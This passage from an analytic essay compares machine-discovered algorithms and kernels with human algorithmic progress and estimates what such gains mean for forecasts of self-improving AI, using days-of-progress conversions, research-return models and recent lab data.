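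AlphaTensor's schemes took longer, and were confirmed to make real programs faster only in May 2026, more than three years after their discovery. *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, an article about the 2022 results, reports that experts thought it far from certain that the schemes would make any practical difference. That judgment still looked sound at the end of 2023, when D'Alberto complained in *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster* (2023) that the new schemes had prompted many publications but few implementations, and concluded that they weren't ready to replace Strassen's.

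Much of that time went by because a scheme is only a list of coefficients, and somebody has to turn it into a fast program. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about 100 schemes, ten kinds of chip, five number formats and 1,000 combinations of settings such as tile sizes make about five million variants. Nobody could write those by hand, so the team built a generator on top of recent compilers. In 8-bit tests on Nvidia's H20 chip, the program selected a fast scheme for 98% of the matrix layers in HunyuanVideo, 86% in Qwen3.5 and 58% in DeepSeek-R1.

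Even a confirmed speedup has not necessarily been deployed. Zhu and colleagues describe their system as practical for production but report no production use, and they planned to release the code only when the paper appeared in print.

Discoveries that a company makes for its own software avoid most of this delay. AlphaDev's sorts entered the C++ library 14 months before DeepMind announced them. The people who ran the search knew the program that needed the result and could test it there. None of the matrix schemes has had a program like this to go into, which is probably one reason none is deployed.

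Recent discoveries may turn out better than they look now, because there has been less time to test them. Six of the 20 or so discoveries published before 2026 (about 30%) are at least confirmed, compared with two of the dozen or so from 2026. Some of the newer ones will move up as outsiders test them. But the gap doesn't reliably predict how many, because the older discoveries include the most famous ones on the list, and famous results attract more testers.

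### Algorithms found by people

The best survey of human progress on algorithms is Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They listed the problems treated as important in 57 textbooks from 11 fields of computer science, going back to the 1960s. This gave 113 "families" of algorithms, such as all the methods for sorting by comparison. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. Because the textbooks fixed the list of problems, families without progress stayed in the count, which avoids much of the publication bias.

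Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement if it always gives an exact answer and, in the worst case, its number of steps grows more slowly with input size than that of earlier algorithms in its family. They found 276 algorithms that were either the first in their family or an improvement. Of these, 113 were the first in their family, which leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family.

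To measure progress, they divided the number of steps in the old algorithm by the number in the new one, at a given input size, and spread the ratio over the years. A million-fold saving over 40 years, for example, is about 41% a year. They compared these rates with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017:

| Input size | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
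|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these 14% started with an exponential-time algorithm and later got one practical for large inputs. Some of the families without progress had no room to improve. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a finding that around half of the problems in one dataset already have exact algorithms with the best possible growth rate. It adds that approximate methods can gain many orders of magnitude more.

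These percentages aren't comparable with the machine shares, because the two counts measure almost opposite things. Only two of the 31 machine discoveries clearly meet Sherry and Thompson's standard, OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 and its satisfiability algorithm, and both exist only on paper. None of the 19 with a measured gain would meet that standard. AlphaDev's sorts and the new kernels save only a constant factor, the Borg rule doesn't give exact optimal answers, and the 48-product scheme has a worse exponent than methods known for decades.

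The survey also credits people with gains that no program has achieved. For example, it includes the Coppersmith–Winograd method of 1990, although Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation. By their formula, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 9/4 would likewise count as making it about 2.3 times as fast to multiply two matrices with a million entries each.

Sherry and Thompson checked whether ignoring constant factors distorts their results. Only 11% of the papers gave exact step counts, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts from published pseudocode for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. In those families, constant factors hadn't grown systematically. They name matrix multiplication, the subject of much machine-discovery work, as a likely exception. The check covers only step counts, not running time.

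For gains in running time, the better comparison is with software tuning. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, argued that software, algorithms and hardware design would have to provide the speedups that smaller transistors no longer bring. Their example was the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows. Tao Schardl, one of the paper's authors, gives a version of the measurements in lecture slides, Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*:

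| Version | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 |
| Java | 2,387 |
| C | 1,156 |
| C, with the loops in a better order | 178 |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 |
| Loops spread over many processor cores | 3.04 |
| Work split recursively to suit the caches | 1.30 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first, and about 3,000 times as fast as plain C. All nine versions use the textbook method, so none of this gain comes from doing fewer operations. In a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, Charles Leiserson put the speedup in the original study at about 60,000 times and said, "You're not going to see that on most applications". Leiserson and colleagues expected gains of this kind to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

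The gains were already shrinking by the last line of Schardl's table. Intel's matrix library beat the hand-tuned code when Schardl repeated the call, taking about 0.30 seconds. The library had seemed slightly slower than the hand-tuned code in the original test, at 0.41 seconds, because that test ran the multiplication only once and the first call is slower than later ones. On a newer machine, a new hand-tuned version was 17% faster than Intel's library on 48 cores but 12% slower on 24.

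Human tuning thus follows the same pattern as the machine-written kernels. Tuned code is many times faster than code that nobody has optimized, but in these comparisons it is at most about 20% faster or slower than the best code.

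## What the record means for forecasts of self-improving AI

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and its tile-size rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so an AI system slightly sped up the training of its own successors. Some forecasters expect gains like this to compound, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next, while others expect them to stay small. Much of the disagreement is about how much progress such a gain produces and how quickly new ones arrive.

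### Days of progress

Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer arithmetic operations. Forecasters therefore multiply the operations in a training run by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute. If a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations and its methods are twice as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is equivalent to 2×10^25 operations with last year's methods.

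Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a gain that makes training g times as efficient is worth

365 × ln(g) / ln(6) days of progress.

A 1% saving in compute means g = 1/0.99, which gives two days. A 15% gain gives 28 days, or about a month.

Other estimates of the yearly growth differ, and so do the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3× for pretraining alone and of 3.5× and 10× for the whole development process. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text; later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all around 3× or 4×.

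| Gain | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less compute | 3.3 days | 2.0 days | 1.6 days |
| 6% faster | 19 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| 15% faster | 46 days | 28 days | 22 days |
| Twice as fast | 230 days | 141 days | 110 days |

In tests by Oliaro and colleagues, AI-written kernels changed the speed of whole language models by at most 6%. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a "speculator", a small model that drafts tokens for a larger one to check, made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the speculator's training. The gain makes running a model cheaper but doesn't directly make training cheaper, so counting it as a month of progress is generous. It's unclear whether the AI changed the method or only ran it.

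Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by 16× to 60× a year. At 60×, a 1% saving equals less than one day of progress.

Few of the discoveries in production add to this account. Google's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would be worth another day and a half if all those machines worked on AI. AlphaDev's sorting routines run mostly in ordinary software. Meta's kernels speed up models that choose advertisements, so they help AI development mainly by bringing in money for more chips. FalconGEMM makes prompt reading 12% faster on the H20, which would be worth about three weeks if training sped up as much, but nobody has reported using it in production.

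### Returns to research effort

A 1% saving moves a lab two days ahead once. For progress to keep accelerating, each gain must also make the next ones come faster. Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones developed for technology in general. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, A grows at a yearly rate proportional to

R^λ / A^β.

Extra effort helps more when λ is larger, and the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as old ones accumulate when β is larger. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort, or how many times efficiency doubles when effort doubles. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

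If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.5, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 8.5, 6 and then 4.2 months. With λ = 0.5, it rises from 12 months to 17 and then 24.

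Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r could well exceed 1 once AI had automated the research. Their critics reply that researchers also need chips for experiments, and that software can't supply those. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates on a logarithmic scale of about 1.3 a year for research compute, 0.85 for labor and 1.1 for efficiency. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labor for one third, effort grew by 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. But if compute then stays fixed and only AI labor grows, effort grows a third as fast as labor, and the effective return falls to about 0.3.

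Whether labor can replace experiments is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labor and compute substitute for each other easily in one model and not at all in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extend the model to AI that does only part of the research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

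r × u × 6.5 > 1,

where u is the rise in research effort that one more index point brings. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold for u is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they put the actual figure at about 9%. Over a 20-point rise in the index, 15% a point would multiply research effort by about 16, and 9% by about 5.6.

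This margin nearly disappears if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and effort still triples. In that case r is 1.63 and the threshold falls to 9.4%, almost exactly the current estimate. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain, and that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

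A faster kernel feeds into this loop in two ways. First, it can make experiments cheaper. If they become 1% cheaper and account for two thirds of research effort, effort rises by about 0.7%. With λ = 1, that adds roughly two and a half days of progress over the first year, about as much as the direct saving. Second, it can add AI labor by making AI researchers cheaper to run. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of research spending goes to AI labor, but if it were 10%, a 15% increase in AI labor would raise total effort by 1.4%, adding about five days of progress over a year.

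### The ceiling on kernel speed

Skeptics argue that kernel gains are small, happen once and are limited by the chip's peak speed. If every kernel in a training run started at 50% of that speed, an example Cunningham and colleagues use, and an AI system raised them all to 100%, the gain would equal 141 days at the sixfold rate, and no further kernel gains would be possible on that chip.

Amdahl's law limits the gains further. If AI can improve only a part of training that takes 20% of the time, eliminating that part entirely is worth 45 days. Progress can accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

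Algorithms can get around the ceiling by using fewer operations, because peak speed limits only how many operations a chip performs each second. Two steps of Strassen's scheme would raise the ceiling by up to 31%. But in 8-bit tests, the scheme was slower than the ordinary method on the H100 and H200, the tested chips most like those used for large training runs. Models can also switch to kinds of attention that need fewer operations, though this may change how well they work.

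Kernel gains can also recur every couple of years, because each new generation of chips needs new kernels. The agent at Nvidia that beat FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell chips needed only seven days. The gains still can't keep growing by large factors, because a new chip mostly sets a new limit for its kernels to approach.

This argument seems right about kernels. It says little about the rest of AI development, where nobody knows of a comparable ceiling.

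### Small gains that arrive faster

The opposing view is that the frequency of gains matters more than the size of any one gain. If algorithmic efficiency already grows sixfold a year, a 1% gain every month compounds to 13% a year, equal to 24 days of progress at that rate. A 1% gain every week compounds to 68% a year, equal to 105 days, and would raise the growth from sixfold to tenfold a year.

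The record offers some evidence that machine search finds speedups sooner than engineers would. Google reported that AlphaEvolve took days to optimize kernels that had taken engineers months. But if engineers would have found the same speedup six months later, the search has only brought the gain forward. With a 1% speedup, the lab gets about two days ahead over those six months, and its lead then stops growing. The argument that self-improvement compounds depends on gains that people would not have found, or would have found much later.

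*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but running it for longer brings less and less. A better robot reaches higher, so each new model may find further improvements to the same algorithm.

If small gains were arriving much faster, long-running public contests in software efficiency should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected seven such series in August 2026 and found no clear acceleration in any of them:

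- In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality on fixed hardware. The time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share.
- The record time for training an image classifier on a standard set of pictures, CIFAR-10, fell by about 23% from 2.59 seconds thanks to an AI system from the company Hiverge. Earlier records by people brought gains of similar size.
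- Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its releases from 2022 to 2025, and the company credits none of this to AI.
- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 675 rating points from better software since 2013. Its developers credited a language model with one change, which made it 0.6% faster.
- Public records for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia and for solving a library of planning problems show no rise in pace either.

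The seventh series was the matrix multiplication exponent. OpenAI's proof of 9/4 has since moved it sharply but has not sped up any program. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek wrote of the nanoGPT results that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead."

METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, since several groups had shown that language models can improve on existing algorithms with little effort. One possible reason is that labs keep better training methods private to preserve their advantage, whereas people who beat the nanoGPT record want to announce it. Labs also restrict what their public models can do. Anthropic, for example, limits how much its model Claude Fable 5 will help with building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. The public series may therefore miss the most important work, but they are evidence that low-effort automated search is not speeding up software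 in general.

### Training methods and data

A third group of forecasters thinks forecasts should not focus on kernels, because most progress comes from training methods and data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by combining each year's public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public training texts. They trained small models on every kind of combination and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The combined gain is about 44-fold, and data account for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

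Patel and Han warn against concluding from this that work on models has little value. They argue that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, and they count FlashAttention among the examples. The days-of-progress conversion undervalues a kernel like that, because it treats the kernel as a saving on a run that was possible anyway. The machine-written attention kernels in this record do the same job as FlashAttention a few percent faster, so they don't appear to make more compute usable in that way.

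Later training can matter even more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded o3 for solving problems. If those scores are on Epoch's index, the 22-point gap is what a 30-fold increase in effective compute would bring, far more than any faster kernel could provide.

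Whether automated search can find improvements of this kind depends largely on how much computation each test takes. Timing a kernel takes seconds, while the largest training runs by Patel and Han used 10^19 operations, which takes about nine hours on a chip that sustains 300 trillion operations a second. A search that tried a thousand ways to filter data at this scale would need some 9,000 chip-hours, which a large lab can easily supply. Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that past improvements in training data look like the sort of thing automated researchers could simply test. But a frontier training run uses millions of times more operations, and what helps a small model may not help a large one. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making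 models faster to run, and less with new model designs.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that could show whether any of this is happening inside a lab. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which training tries to reduce.

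*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, this means the yearly rise in the average probability of the correct token went from 2% to 17%. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

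Faster kernels can explain very little of this. They help only by letting a lab do more training in the same time. Under a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. The loss on code is probably below 1, so doubling the compute would lower it by at most 0.034, about a fifth of one year's fall at the new pace. Even if AI had doubled the speed of every part of OpenAI's training, most of the change would need another explanation. A 1% saving would lower the loss by at most 0.0005, about as much as it now falls in a day.

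The forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, combined two years of mostly human research, and then used computing power it had already built up. gw doesn't claim this is certain, only that other explanations have to improve on it.

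Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then started improving again with GPT-5.3. A backlog would produce this pattern of a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall. If that is the cause, the sevenfold figure is high in large part because the earlier period was so slow. The measurement may also distort the shape of the curve, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and used only a small test sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the pattern is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

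Two general capability indices stayed on trend while perplexity did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll, describes METR's hypothesis that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

None of this rules out a large contribution from AI. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which may have helped two years of research come together sooner. That would count as assisting researchers rather than discovering an algorithm. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, so he seems to expect the main effect of AI discovery to come after the acceleration already in the data.

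### Anthropic's account

Anthropic responded with its own figures on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have usually been too high.

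This affects the conversion into days, because outsiders calculate algorithmic efficiency by dividing a model's capability, measured in effective compute, by their estimate of the operations its developer used. If their estimates were right for the models of 2025 but double the true number for those of 2026, the sixfold growth was really twelvefold, and a 1% saving would be worth a day and a half.

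It also supports the view that faster kernels don't explain the rise in capability. A faster kernel runs the same number of operations in less time, so capability that rises while operations stay below 10^26 must come from something else, such as better data, model designs or reinforcement learning. Kernel gains still help Anthropic by freeing time on its chips for more experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

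How much of that progress came from AI systems is a separate question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up the work, but that AI can't yet design and build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since an agent can write many lines that implement a person's idea.

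Outsiders have other explanations for the speedup in Anthropic's results. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first change, because they were still too weak. The second could be the result of Anthropic adopting the same method later. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, a format that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

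The capability gains that forecasters can see from outside have plausible causes that don't involve machine-discovered algorithms, while the gains that clearly do involve them are worth days or weeks of progress. Labs' internal records could look different. To settle the matter, Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. The last figure would be the most useful, provided labs weighted each advance by the compute it saved, because a hundred kernel improvements of 0.1% each would save less than one training method that halved the compute.
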